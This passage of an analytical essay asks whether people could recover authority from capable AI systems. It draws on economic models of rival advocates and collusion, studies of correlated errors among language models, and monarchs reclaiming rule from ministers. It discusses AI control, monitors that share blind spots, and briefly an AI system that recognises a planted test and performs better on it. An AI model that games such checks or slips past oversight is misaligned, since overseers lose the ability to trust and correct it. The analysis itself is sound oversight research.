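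This disagreement is only partly about words. An honest AI adviser could supply the judging half of principal competence to a principal who had lost it, but only if she asked for advice and acted on it. Another commenter on the paper gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela but either did not ask or did not listen. Davidson himself sketched a future in which voters and companies prefer AI that flatters them, so honest warnings reach only a minority. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not likely.

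### Time to correct course

Davidson also argues that a gradual loss of control would leave time to respond. People would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and could use AI to help solve it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason to expect time to respond in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish how fast developers improve AI from how fast organisations change their work to use it, and expect those changes to take decades, as they did with electricity. This would give laws, institutions and working practices time to adapt.

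The uneven adoption of AI agents so far gives both sides some support. The Decoder found that agents are thriving in software development but barely present elsewhere, which fits slow diffusion. But within software development, experienced users give up the approval step more often than new ones, so control over a task can pass to an agent quickly once an organisation has adopted it.

Slow change also helps only a principal who acts in time. In the cost test set out earlier, with a drift loss of 10 a year, a five-year horizon and a switching cost of 5, taking the work back is worthwhile as long as the principal's performance gap is below 9. If the gap starts at 2 and widens by 1 a year, she has seven years to act; at half that rate, she has fourteen. But over fourteen years many of the staff who once did the work will retire, and their successors may never learn it. Governments may also fail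 to act on clear warnings. One reply to Roger, who expected politicians to change systems with obviously bad results, gave the example of climate change, where coordinated action remains insufficient despite a broad scientific consensus. A single firm can act more easily because it can change its AI supplier without waiting for the rest of the world.

### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

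Matthew Barnett, replying to Millidge on LessWrong, agrees that humanity will probably lose its dominant position, even under strict regulation and without violence, but denies that this has to be bad. His view is easy to confuse with the more optimistic claim that people can take authority back. Many individual aristocrats gained from industrialisation even as their class declined. Barnett thinks that sophisticated AI systems may deserve moral consideration in their own right, so people could share control of the future with them much as parents do with their children. He has also compared people in such a future to retirees, who live on savings and legal protection without having to work.

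Davidson suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good because the AI would serve human interests better than people do. Barnett's argument, by contrast, is meant to hold even for AI systems with goals of their own. Neither argument shows that anyone could take authority back. If AI systems governed well, obeyed the law and made everyone richer, but no human institution could remove them, Barnett could call the result a success even though the claim that authority stays recoverable would be false.

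Critics asked Barnett what people would have to offer in trade once machines did everything better, and why far more capable systems would obey laws that protect the weak. One compared humans to chimpanzees, who could not have set up a legal system to keep people out of their forests. Barnett answered that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society combined and still lives safely under its laws. But humans wrote those laws for humans, who need one another's work. Anyone unsure whether AI systems would uphold them has a reason to keep the power to take authority back, even if they find Barnett's ethics persuasive.

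## The case for reclaiming authority through rival agents

A patient who knows no medicine can get a second opinion, and a defendant who knows no law can hire a lawyer to answer the prosecutor. Supporters of the third view think people could control capable AI systems in much the same way, without becoming experts themselves. The insurer in the earlier examples could let one AI system settle its claims and have a second, from another company, look for the first one's mistakes. The insurer might then keep real authority over its claims without training any claims handlers. If the first system drifted too far from what the insurer wanted, the second could take over its work.

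This view shares much of the one-way view's account of skill. The insurer's staff may never again match the machine, but on this view they do not have to. The insurer needs the second system to expose the first one's faults, and a way to decide which to believe when the two disagree. Economists have studied both problems, though with human experts in mind.

### Why opponents can reveal more than a neutral investigator

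Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why an organisation might rely on partisans instead of one neutral investigator. They argue that it often cannot reward people for how well they have searched, so it has to reward them according to the decision that follows.

In a hypothetical example, a company can move its factory north, move it south or leave it where it is. Looking for a good case for one site takes an investigator one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The company moves if it sees a good case for only one site, and stays if it sees one for both or neither. It pays a bonus only if it moves, because an investigator could earn a bonus for staying by doing nothing.

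A single investigator produces a move 48% of the time if she searches both sites and 40% of the time if she searches only one. The second search adds just 8 percentage points to her chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 to make that search worthwhile. The company then expects to pay 6 for work that costs her 2. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would be large enough.

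Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each only if it chooses the site she argues for. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, and one who does not search never wins. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each of them search, and the company expects to pay 2 in total. The single investigator costs more because, once she has found a case for the north, finding one for the south would lose her the bonus, so she would prefer not to look, or to hide what she found. The southern advocate does not have this conflict, since she can win her bonus only by looking for a case for the south.

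The company in this example can recognise a good case, and nobody can forge one. An insurer whose two AI systems cite conflicting precedents gets the same benefit only if somebody can check that the precedents exist and apply.

### When a second expert adds nothing

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, consider advisers who offer no proof of what they say. They start from an older model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with a single adviser. Suppose the right amount to spend on flood defences could be anything from 0 to 100. The adviser knows the figure, but always wants to spend 2.5 more than the principal would. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 2.5 to each. The most informative advice she can trust is one of four ranges: 0 to 10, 10 to 30, 30 to 60, or 60 to 100. She then spends the midpoint of the range he names.

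He has no reason to name the wrong range. If the right amount is exactly 30, he would like her to spend 32.5, which is halfway between the 20 and 45 she would spend if he named the lower or higher neighbouring range. If the right amount is below 30, he prefers to name the lower range, and if it is above 30, the higher one. A larger bias makes the ranges coarser, and an adviser with a bias of 25 or more can tell her nothing useful.

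Krishna and Morgan add a second adviser who also knows the right figure and speaks after hearing the first. If both advisers want to spend too much, adding the second doesn't help the principal. In one example, where the second adviser's bias is about 11, they describe an outcome in which the advice no longer distinguishes between amounts above 34. The principal's average squared error then works out to about three times what it would be with the first adviser alone. She should consult only the more loyal adviser, and even the less loyal one would agree to this before learning the facts.

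If one adviser wants to spend too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps, unless both are extremists. Together they may reveal the exact figure over part of the range, even when neither would have revealed anything alone. This is roughly because an adviser who exaggerates in one direction faces another who gains by correcting him. A single round of advice never reveals everything, but the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can.

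The claim that entanglement is irreversible would be more convincing if all the available AI systems drifted in the same direction. Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that a rival would then be useless as an adviser. For example, if every vendor trains its claims system to close cases quickly, any two systems will both favour overpayment, and the insurer will gain little by using one to check the other.

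The principal in the model also knows the direction and size of each adviser's bias. A minister usually knows which of her advisers is the hawk, but a company that buys two AI systems may not know which way either one is biased. Finding out requires some of the competence that the rival system was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

Opposed interests can also disappear after the principal has hired both agents. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) gives the example of an owner, a worker and an engineer who supervises the worker. The engineer inspects a sample of the pieces the worker makes, while the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the owner can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, she can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's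 report.

That arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Suppose an adverse report would cost the worker 50. If he gives the engineer a favour worth less than 50 to keep quiet, both men are better off. The owner could offer the engineer a bonus of more than 50 for each adverse report, but then the two men would profit from faulty pieces and could share the bonus. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner has no other evidence of quality, she gains nothing from the engineer and would not hire him. She does better if she later gets some evidence, such as customers' complaints, because she can tie the engineer's pay to it.

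The favours are usually harder to prove than a payment of money. Workers reward a lenient foreman by causing no trouble in the workshop, and defence contractors give jobs to officials who once dealt with them. Such understandings take time to form, so Tirole sees a case for keeping supervisors with the same people for only a short time. He gives this as one reason organisations move managers between posts and hire outside consultants. He also concedes that creating a special police force to check the police leaves open who would check that force.

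The insurer could copy this remedy by changing its checking system every year or two, as some firms change auditors, but it would pay a switching cost each time. An AI system has no career to protect, but the company that supplies it may want the other supplier's business, or may sell both systems under different names. Rotation also achieves little if each new system is similar to the one it replaces.

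### Shared mistakes

Two advisers can let the same errors through without colluding. Suppose the insurer's claims system makes 1,000 mistakes a year, and each of two AI advisers misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both advisers miss 4%, or 40 mistakes. If instead half of each adviser's misses have a common cause, such as the same error in the texts both systems learned from, both miss the 100 mistakes that this cause affects. Each also misses 100 of the remaining 900, and about 11 of those overlap by chance. Both advisers then miss about 111 mistakes, or 11%, nearly three times as many as before.

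Adding advisers who share the common cause does not help much. With three of them, about 101 mistakes would get past all three, compared with 8 if the advisers were independent. However many the insurer hired, at least 100 mistakes would get past all of them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of overlap. They start from the formula

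(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

in which chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The two overlapping advisers both catch 711 mistakes and both miss 111, so they agree on 82% of them. Independent advisers would agree on 68%. Their score is therefore 0.14 divided by 0.32, or 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than chance and 1 means identical. For questions with several possible answers, Goel and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as disagreement and take account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

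They applied the measure to 130 language models. To keep the comparison fair, they sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This counts against the rival view, since people will want rivals most when the agent is too capable for them to check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters to a principal who compares two models' answers, because different wrong answers alert her to a problem and identical ones don't. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13%.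 Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate pairs also shared more, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

Different brand names are poor evidence that two models are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both failed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who relied on those two models to check each other would have had almost no protection against their shared errors.

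Some of this overlap may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a hard set of over 12,000 multiple-choice problems. All 37 failed the same 160 problems, but they seldom all chose the same wrong answer. On seven problems, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but in six of those the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Accurate models will agree when the answer key is mistaken, so mistaken keys could explain part of the rise in shared error with accuracy. They probably do not explain all of it, since the study found that the official answer was correct in most of the problems that every model failed.

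Newer evidence from legal questions is no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of this gap, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones would lower the result anyway. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but this makes the panel look better than it is, because on questions with four options, 15 independent guessers would include a correct answer almost 99% of the time. The insurer needs a way to identify which model is right, and voting did not provide one.

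AI systems are also biased judges of one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Chinese Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Qwen model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot reward the correct answer. A rival less capable than the agent would therefore raise many objections to sound work.

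Nearly all these results come from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown correlation, not causation. None of the studies measured whether one AI system notices another pursuing the wrong aim. Two models could share a misunderstanding of Colombian contract law and still differ over whether to inflate an insurance payment. Still, the findings show that a buyer should not assume that two systems are independent, and that pairing the best available systems may be the worst choice.

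### Three rulers and their new forces

For centuries, rulers have tried to recover power by using rival agents, who were usually armed. These cases show what can happen to a principal after the rival wins, though they offer little evidence about who gives better advice.

In fourteenth-century Japan the emperor reigned in Kyoto, while a military government at Kamakura, the shogunate, controlled the warriors. Emperor Go-Daigo wanted to rule in person but had few troops, and the shogunate exiled him in 1332 after his rising against it failed. When he escaped in 1333, the shogunate sent one of its generals, Ashikaga Takauji, against him. Takauji changed sides and took Kyoto, and another warrior, Nitta Yoshisada, destroyed the government at Kamakura.

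Go-Daigo ruled for about three years. Takauji broke with him in 1335, and many warriors followed Takauji because they had looked to him for land and rewards. The emperor then set Nitta against him, as the rival view recommends. Nitta and his allies drove Takauji out of Kyoto early in 1336, but Takauji came back within months with a new army and put a different emperor on the throne. He became shogun in 1338. Ten years after Go-Daigo's victory, Takauji and his brother Tadayoshi held real authority in Kyoto and over much of the country. Go-Daigo was dead, and his son led a rival court in the mountains at Yoshino.

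The Ottoman sultans faced a similar problem with the Janissaries, their standing infantry, who removed rulers that threatened their privileges. Selim III built a new army on European lines, but a rival force protects a principal only if he is willing to use it. When Janissaries and their allies rebelled in 1807, Selim disbanded the new army to appease them, and they deposed him anyway.

Mahmud II came to the throne in 1808 and waited 18 years before confronting the Janissaries. In that time he promoted loyal officers within the corps, won over senior clerics and strengthened the artillery. In 1826 he announced a new force with European drill, and the Janissaries rebelled. The new force had barely begun to train, so his gunners and other loyal troops did most of the fighting. They shelled the barracks and killed thousands, and Mahmud abolished the corps. He recruited most of its replacement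 only after the revolt, which left him weak when Russia attacked in 1828.

In 1836 Mahmud held real authority over the army and the central government, but not over all his provinces. Before destroying the Janissaries, he had asked Muhammad Ali, his governor in Egypt, to send a modern army against Greek rebels. Muhammad Ali later used his army to seize Syria, defeated the sultan's troops at Konya in 1832, and still governed Syria in 1836. Mahmud kept control of the gunners he paid and promoted himself, but lost territory to an ally who had his own revenue and soldiers.

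Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868 is the weakest test, because the principal, the emperor, hardly took part. Warriors from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew the last shogunate in the name of the 15-year-old emperor. Ōkubo Toshimichi, a former Satsuma samurai and the home minister, was the most powerful man in Japan when assassins killed him in May 1878. Itō Hirobumi of Chōshū and a few colleagues then took the lead. The emperor had regained the formal authority that the shoguns had exercised, but his ministers made most of the decisions.

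The new rulers were careful not to repeat Go-Daigo's mistake. Their victory had depended on the armies of the domains, so from 1873 they built a conscript army that answered to the central government. This army defeated a rebellion of Satsuma samurai in 1877.

In these three well-known cases, the outcome depended less on the rival's skill than on whether the rival still needed the principal after the old agent was gone. Three such cases are not enough to estimate how often rivals turn on their principals.

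### When a rival serves the principal

A rival that wins the contest becomes the principal's main agent, so she needs to be able to dismiss it too. Mahmud could replace a commander of gunners, but Go-Daigo could not replace Takauji. An insurer that keeps its own claims records in a form several suppliers can use is closer to Mahmud's position. If the second supplier takes over the records and the staff who understand them, the insurer is closer to Go-Daigo's. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, but switching agents does not by itself prevent the new suppliers from becoming as hard to remove as the old one.

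Keeping a rival ready costs money. In the late case of the earlier cost test, moving to a rival cost 20. Suppose the insurer could cut that to 5 by running the second system alongside the first, at 2 a year. Over five years it would spend 10 to save 15 on a switch that might never happen. On switching costs alone, the arrangement pays only if the chance of a switch is above two in three. Mistakes the rival catches in the meantime could justify the expense much sooner, as could better behaviour from a supplier who knows a replacement is ready. An activist fund, which buys shares to challenge a company's managers, can have a similar effect on managers it never removes.

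The principal also has to deal with disagreement between the systems. Suppose the insurer settles 100,000 claims a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The two advisers with overlapping blind spots catch 889 of these errors. If each adviser also wrongly objects to 5% of the sound decisions, independently of the other, they raise about 9,650 false alarms, so only about one objection in twelve is justified. An insurer with nobody who can judge claims would have to act on all the objections or none.

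The insurer could instead overturn a decision only when both advisers object. It would then correct 711 mistakes and wrongly overturn about 250 sound decisions, without understanding any of them. The most attractive feature of the rival view is that a simple rule replaces expertise. But the rule works because the advisers' false alarms are independent. If half of each adviser's false alarms came from a cause they shared, the insurer would wrongly overturn about 2,540 sound decisions to correct the same 711 mistakes. To find out which situation it was in, it would need some claims whose right answers it already knew.

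A rival agent is therefore most useful where results eventually become visible, as when a policyholder sues or a bridge cracks. The principal can then reward whichever system proved right, as Tirole's owner could once she saw customers' complaints. Long-range policy seldom produces such clear results, so the principal has to rely on advisers whose quality she can hardly measure.

An honest and very capable AI adviser, of the kind Davidson hopes for, could make the principal's right to overrule the agent valuable again, even if she learned nothing about the work herself. This works only if the adviser's goals match hers. If the adviser is biased and she follows its advice anyway, some of the agent's real authority passes to the adviser rather than to her.

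A rival adviser can make a manager more competent or become a second system she depends on. The outcome depends largely on what she could do if the adviser were wrong. A manager who asks it to explain its objections, checks a sample of them and gradually learns to spot bad claims is gaining competence of her own. If she asks only which system is right, she depends on the adviser as much as she used to depend on the agent. An institution can gain competence in a similar way by employing experts who answer to it, as the US Congress did when it set up the Congressional Budget Office.

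She may still be safer than before. Two suppliers would find it harder to cheat her than one would, because each would profit from exposing the other. She can also test the adviser by planting mistakes she already knows about, though a system that recognises the test may perform better on it than on real claims. But her protection depends on the two systems being different in a way she cannot see for herself. If one supplier bought the other, or both began to train their systems on the same material, the systems could start to miss the same mistakes while raising as many objections as before.

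## Monarchs who took back rule from ministers and regents

Most of the rulers in this section had an undisputed right to dismiss the person governing in their name, so a formal title alone cannot explain why only some of them took back authority. Some used that right and ruled for decades, while one issued reform edicts for about a hundred days and spent the rest of his life as a prisoner. Other possible explanations are who commanded the troops, who controlled the revenue, who obeyed the ruler's orders, and how long the ruler had been a figurehead.

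### The Kangxi emperor and Oboi

The Kangxi emperor of China came to the throne in 1661 as a small boy, with four Manchu nobles as regents. *Policies and Institutions of the Oboi Regency 1661–1669* (1973) describes them as governing together for about five years, until one of them, Oboi, concentrated power in his own hands.

The dates here come from *Timeline of the Oboi regency*, which the Wikipedia editor Madalibi compiled from historians' books. In August 1667 the Kangxi emperor's grandmother proposed that the Ministry of Rites choose a lucky day for him to begin ruling in person. The regents agreed because they expected a date some years away, but the ministry chose one four days later. Kangxi, aged 13, then had full formal authority, but Oboi went on governing. Within two weeks a council of princes and ministers had condemned another regent, Suksaha, who had asked to retire, and he was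 dead.

Kangxi spent the next two years preparing to take back power. Late in 1668 he asked a Jesuit astronomer to check the calendar produced by the regents' appointees, and a commission full of the emperor's supporters upheld the astronomer's complaints. This may have shown Kangxi which officials would side with him on a small matter, though he may have asked only because he wanted a better calendar. In February 1669 he moved to a palace beyond the reach of the imperial bodyguard, which was loyal to Oboi.

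On 14 June Kangxi issued an edict accusing Oboi of handing offices to friends and blocking reports meant for the throne. Officers immediately arrested Oboi, 14 of his followers and the other surviving regent. The council that had condemned Suksaha tried them under a prince allied to the emperor and announced its verdict 12 days later. Kangxi confirmed nine death sentences but let Oboi live in prison.

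The Kangxi Emperor could take back power from Oboi without governing better than him, as long as he had people who would carry out an arrest and a council that would convict. Oboi's power came largely from positions at court, which Kangxi could give to other people once Oboi was imprisoned.

Wu Sangui was much harder to remove than Oboi. According to *Three Impeachments*, the Manchus had left the conquest and government of southern China to Wu and two other Chinese warlords. Wu offered to withdraw from the southwest as a test of the young Kangxi emperor, and many advisers thought him indispensable there. Kangxi accepted the offer in 1673, and Wu rebelled. The emperor later recalled that nobody at court had predicted the rebellion. He had removed Oboi in a fortnight, but the war with Wu and his allies lasted eight years because Wu had his own army and territory.

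### The Guangxu emperor in 1898

The Guangxu emperor held the same throne two centuries later. His aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, had made him emperor when he was a child and ruled as regent. She formally retired in 1889 but still read important state papers and influenced senior appointments. In June 1898 he began issuing edicts to reform schools, examinations, the army and the civil service. Most provincial governors delayed or ignored them. In September he dismissed the heads of the Ministry of Rites for obstructing a petition. This alarmed other senior officials, and some of them turned to Cixi.

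Cixi's ally Ronglu commanded the main forces near Beijing. The emperor's supporters asked Yuan Shikai, a general under Ronglu with about 7,000 modern troops, to move against Ronglu and Cixi. Yuan informed Ronglu instead. Historians disagree about whether his report prompted Cixi's coup or reached her after she had acted. On 21 September she took back the government through an edict in the emperor's name and confined him to an island in the palace grounds. He remained emperor until he died in 1908.

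Kangxi got away from the hostile guards before he gave the order, whereas Guangxu gave his orders before looking for soldiers. Better timing might not have saved Guangxu, though, because Cixi was the senior member of the dynasty, and officials who obeyed her could believe they were obeying the throne. In 1669 Kangxi's grandmother held that position, and she supported him.

### Money, soldiers and years as a figurehead

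Louis XIV of France did not have to remove his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, who died in March 1661. The next day Louis, aged 22, told his ministers that he would govern without a chief minister and that they should sign nothing without his order. Nicolas Fouquet, the superintendent of finances, was harder to remove because his personal credit helped the crown borrow. Louis kept him in office for six months while Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who had managed Mazarin's fortune, examined the accounts. Musketeers then arrested Fouquet at Nantes, far from his friends in Paris. Louis abolished his post and began approving spending himself. He could do without Fouquet because Colbert supplied the financial knowledge that the king lacked.

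Germany's constitution let the emperor appoint and dismiss the chancellor. Otto von Bismarck had governed Prussia, and then the German Empire, for almost 28 years when Wilhelm II, who had been emperor for less than two, forced him to resign in March 1890. The army had sworn loyalty to the monarch, and Wilhelm's grandfather had kept firm control of it, so the crown had never become purely ceremonial. Bismarck had just lost his majority in parliament, and when he appealed to his fellow ministers, they did not resign with him, although his son soon did.

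Victor Emmanuel III of Italy had let Benito Mussolini govern for more than 20 years, but Italian officers still swore loyalty to the king. By July 1943 the Allies had landed in Sicily, and Mussolini's own Fascist Grand Council voted to ask the king to resume command of the armed forces. The king dismissed Mussolini the next afternoon. Military police arrested him as he left, and the Fascist militia did not fight for him. When Italy announced its surrender to the Allies 45 days later, German troops seized Rome and the north, and the king fled south. German paratroopers freed Mussolini, who then headed a client government under German protection. Italian forces had accepted the king's order, but he had no authority over the German army.

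Two dynasties spent much longer as figureheads. One was the Merovingian dynasty of Frankish kings. Childeric II tried to rule in person, and nobles murdered him in 675. Under his successors, power passed increasingly to the mayors of the palace, who ran the royal household and led armies. Chilperic II went to war alongside one mayor against another, Charles Martel, and lost. From 737 to 743 the Franks had no king at all, and Charles and then his sons governed anyway. In 751 Charles's son Pippin obtained the pope's approval, took the crown and sent the last Merovingian, Childeric III, to a monastery. The picture of these kings as idlers travelling by ox-cart comes from Einhard, a courtier of the family that replaced them, and is probably exaggerated.

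In Nepal, the Rana family had been hereditary prime ministers since the mid-nineteenth century and controlled the army and the revenue. King Tribhuvan escaped to the Indian embassy in November 1950 and flew to Delhi. The Ranas put his three-year-old grandson on the throne, but India refused to recognise the child, and Nepali rebels attacked from Indian territory. The Ranas gave way, and Tribhuvan returned in February 1951. His family could still recover power after a century as figureheads because their royal title gave India and the rebels someone to restore. At first he had to share power with a cabinet that included Ranas, and India gained great influence over his government.

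| Ruler | Commander of the troops | Control of revenue | Response to the ruler's bid | Time as a figurehead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis XIV, 1661 | The king | Fouquet | Ministers and musketeers obeyed | About 10 years after coming of age |
| Kangxi, 1669 | Divided, with the bodyguard loyal to Oboi | Oboi's government | Officers and the council obeyed | 8 years, including 2 of formal personal rule |
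| Wilhelm II, 1890 | The emperor | Ministers and parliament | Ministers accepted the dismissal | Under 2 years, and only in part |
| Victor Emmanuel III, 1943 | Officers loyal to the king | Mussolini's government | Army and police obeyed, Germany did not | Over 20 years, in part |
| Tribhuvan, 1951 | The Ranas | The Ranas | The Ranas resisted until India and the rebels pressed them | About a century for the dynasty |
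| Merovingians, 675–751 | Mostly the mayors | Mostly the mayors | Too few nobles supported the kings | About 75 years |
| Guangxu, 1898 | Ronglu, for Cixi | Ministries and governors | Most governors delayed, Yuan informed Ronglu | 9 years of formal personal rule |

Control of revenue predicts success poorly, since Louis and Kangxi both succeeded after starting without it. It probably matters most when the agent uses it to pay soldiers, as the Ranas did. The time a monarch had spent as a figurehead is also a weak predictor. Guangxu failed after nine years of nominal rule, while Victor Emmanuel could still dismiss Mussolini after twenty.

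Obedience at the moment of dismissal fits the cases best, but the explanation is partly circular, because a successful dismissal is more or less an order that people obey. The explanation is useful only if a ruler can judge obedience beforehand. Soldiers' oaths and the Kangxi emperor's success in the calendar dispute were signs that people would obey, while the governors' neglect of Guangxu's edicts was a sign that they would not. The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II built up obedience by promoting loyal officers for years before he moved against the Janissaries.

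These cases don't give a success rate, because the rulers are famous for the dramatic things that happened to them. General histories are less likely to include figureheads who never tried to regain power or whose ministers stopped them quietly. The number of successes also depends on the date chosen, since Victor Emmanuel looks like a success in July 1943 but much less like one in September.

### Intervening for a while and then withdrawing

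Kangxi could replace Oboi, but some agents are too useful or too well placed to replace. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared model a government that leaves a province to a local ruler who is better at keeping order there. The government sees riots and raids but not how hard he works to prevent them, so after a bad one it cannot tell negligence from bad luck. It can intervene and keep order itself, with as much force as it chooses. Any force beyond what that task requires harms both sides and serves only as punishment.

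If a government and a local ruler dealt with each other only once, the ruler would make no effort to keep order, and the government would take over with as little force as possible. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the government can leave him in charge until a disturbance exceeds some threshold, punish him for a while, and then withdraw. The threat is credible, even though the campaign would be expensive, because a government that failed to carry it out would lose his future cooperation and have to keep order itself.

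Suppose the province costs the government 2 a year under a hard-working local ruler, 6 under direct rule with minimum force, and 10 during a punitive campaign. A year of campaigning then costs 4 more than direct rule, and a year of cooperation costs 4 less. Ignoring discounting, a one-year campaign is worthwhile only if at least one year of cooperation follows. If the campaign cost 14, the government would need two years of cooperation. An endless campaign would be worse each year than direct rule, so the government would abandon it, and the local ruler knows this. Costly intervention therefore has to be temporary, and harsher intervention has to give way to cooperation sooner.

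The government chooses the level of force, i, at which extra force and extra time are equally cheap ways of hurting the local ruler:

A ÷ g′(i) = (D + Ai) ÷ (g(i) − η).

Here A is the government's cost per unit of force, g(i) is the harm to the local ruler in each period of intervention, and g′(i) is the extra harm from slightly more force. D is the extra cost of direct rule over cooperation, and η is the burden on the local ruler of working hard. Beyond this level, more force would make the whole punishment milder, because the government would have to end it much earlier. A government that could bind itself in advance would instead threaten to intervene forever. This harsher threat would deter the local ruler more, so the government would have to carry it out less often.

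Padró i Miquel and Yared illustrate the pattern with Rome, which left much of its frontier to client kings and tribes. In AD 9 Arminius, a German noble with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. Rome answered with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16, after which the emperor Tiberius recalled his general and returned to managing the tribes through diplomacy. Rome later made a nephew of Arminius king of their tribe. The example shows that the cycle can occur but does not test the model against other explanations, such as the cost of occupying Germany.

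In an extension of the model, the government can also replace the local ruler with an identical one. If the cost of replacement is below a certain level, the government punishes him only by replacing him, and above that level only by intervening. This roughly matches Kangxi's treatment of Oboi, whom he could replace, and of Wu, against whom he had to send armies. But the model assumes the government always has forces that obey it. Guangxu and the later Merovingians had none, so they could not credibly have threatened to intervene.

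### Whether the rulers then governed well

Kangxi's later record is mostly good. Spence (2008), in *The K'ang-hsi Reign*, ranks him among China's greatest rulers but notes his errors of judgment. Kangxi also delegated heavily again. *Three Impeachments* traces the rise of Mingju, a minister who had supported accepting Wu's withdrawal and by 1681 was placing officials of his own choice in senior posts. A censor later accused Mingju of corruption, and the emperor removed him as grand secretary in 1688 without a war. Louis XIV worked at governing for the remaining 54 years of his life and made his ministers answer to him, but his wars left France deeply in debt.

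Bismarck's dismissal is the disputed case. He had kept a secret treaty with Russia under which each country would stay neutral in most wars the other fought. It came up for renewal in 1890, and Wilhelm first told the Russian ambassador he would renew it. Foreign ministry officials and the new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, a general with little experience of diplomacy, then persuaded him to let it lapse. By 1894 Russia and France were allies, and Germany faced a possible war on two fronts. On this account, Wilhelm had the authority to remove Bismarck but lacked the competence to do Bismarck's work or to judge the advice of those who took it over.

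Bismarck's defenders may overstate what Germany lost when Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890. Bismarck had himself damaged relations with Russia in 1887 by stopping the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security, which helped push Russia towards French lenders. By 1890 he was 74 and considering a confrontation with parliament that might have ended in a coup, so keeping him would also have been risky.

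Historians disagree about who governed Germany after Bismarck left. John Röhl argued that Wilhelm II established personal rule in the 1890s, with control over appointments and great influence on policy. Hans-Ulrich Wehler saw Wilhelm as a weak emperor, behind whom officials, generals and interest groups competed for power. If Wehler was right, Wilhelm removed his most powerful agent without gaining much real authority for himself.

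## Shareholders and boards that tried to remove managers

A monarch can decide alone to dismiss a minister, though he needs other people to obey. A large company may have hundreds of thousands of owners, most of whom have never met. The argument that people could redirect AI-run firms because they would own them depends on such owners being able to act together.

### Ownership without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the shareholders of America's biggest companies had largely stopped controlling them. They examined who could in practice choose the board at each of the 200 largest companies outside banking. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, nobody owned a large enough block of shares to choose the board, and the managers were in control. At US Steel and the telephone company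 AT&T, the largest shareholder owned less than 1% of the shares.

Shareholders who do not attend the annual meeting can sign a proxy, a form that lets somebody else vote for them. Berle and Means pointed out that the managers sent out the forms and chose who would cast the votes. Since most shareholders either signed or did nothing, the managers could more or less pick their own successors.

It is often sensible for a small shareholder to do nothing about a poor chief executive. Suppose he is costing a $10 billion company 5% of its value, and a campaign to remove him would cost $5 million. Removing him would gain shareholders $500 million in total, but a shareholder with 0.1% would gain only $500,000 and would have to pay the whole $5 million if she ran the campaign. Running it is worthwhile only for someone who owns at least 1% of the company if success is certain, or 2.5% if the chance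 of success is 40%. Everyone else does better to wait for another owner to act. The managers don't have this problem, because they can defend themselves with the company's money.

An unhappy shareholder can also sell, which gets her money out but leaves the managers where they are.

### Ways round the problem

A buyer who acquires the whole company keeps the whole gain from better management, but the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart found in 1980 that small shareholders may have reason not to sell. Suppose the shares trade at 100 and would be worth 120 under better managers, and a bidder offers 110. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed would rather keep her shares until they are worth 120. If all the shareholders reason this way, the bid fails. A bidder can partly avoid this problem by quietly buying some shares at 100 first. US companies also adopted takeover defences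 in the 1980s, and the courts upheld many of them.

In a proxy contest, a challenger nominates candidates for the board and asks the other shareholders to vote for them. This is much cheaper than buying the company, though the challenger gains only on the shares it already owns.

Activist hedge funds try to make that gain large enough by buying several percent of a company at the market price, announcing their stake, and pressing for changes. Their managers typically keep a fifth of the profits, so they have more reason to make the effort than the managers of an ordinary mutual fund. The hedge funds also have no other business with the companies they challenge, whereas a mutual fund group may hope to sell those companies services.

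### What activist funds achieve

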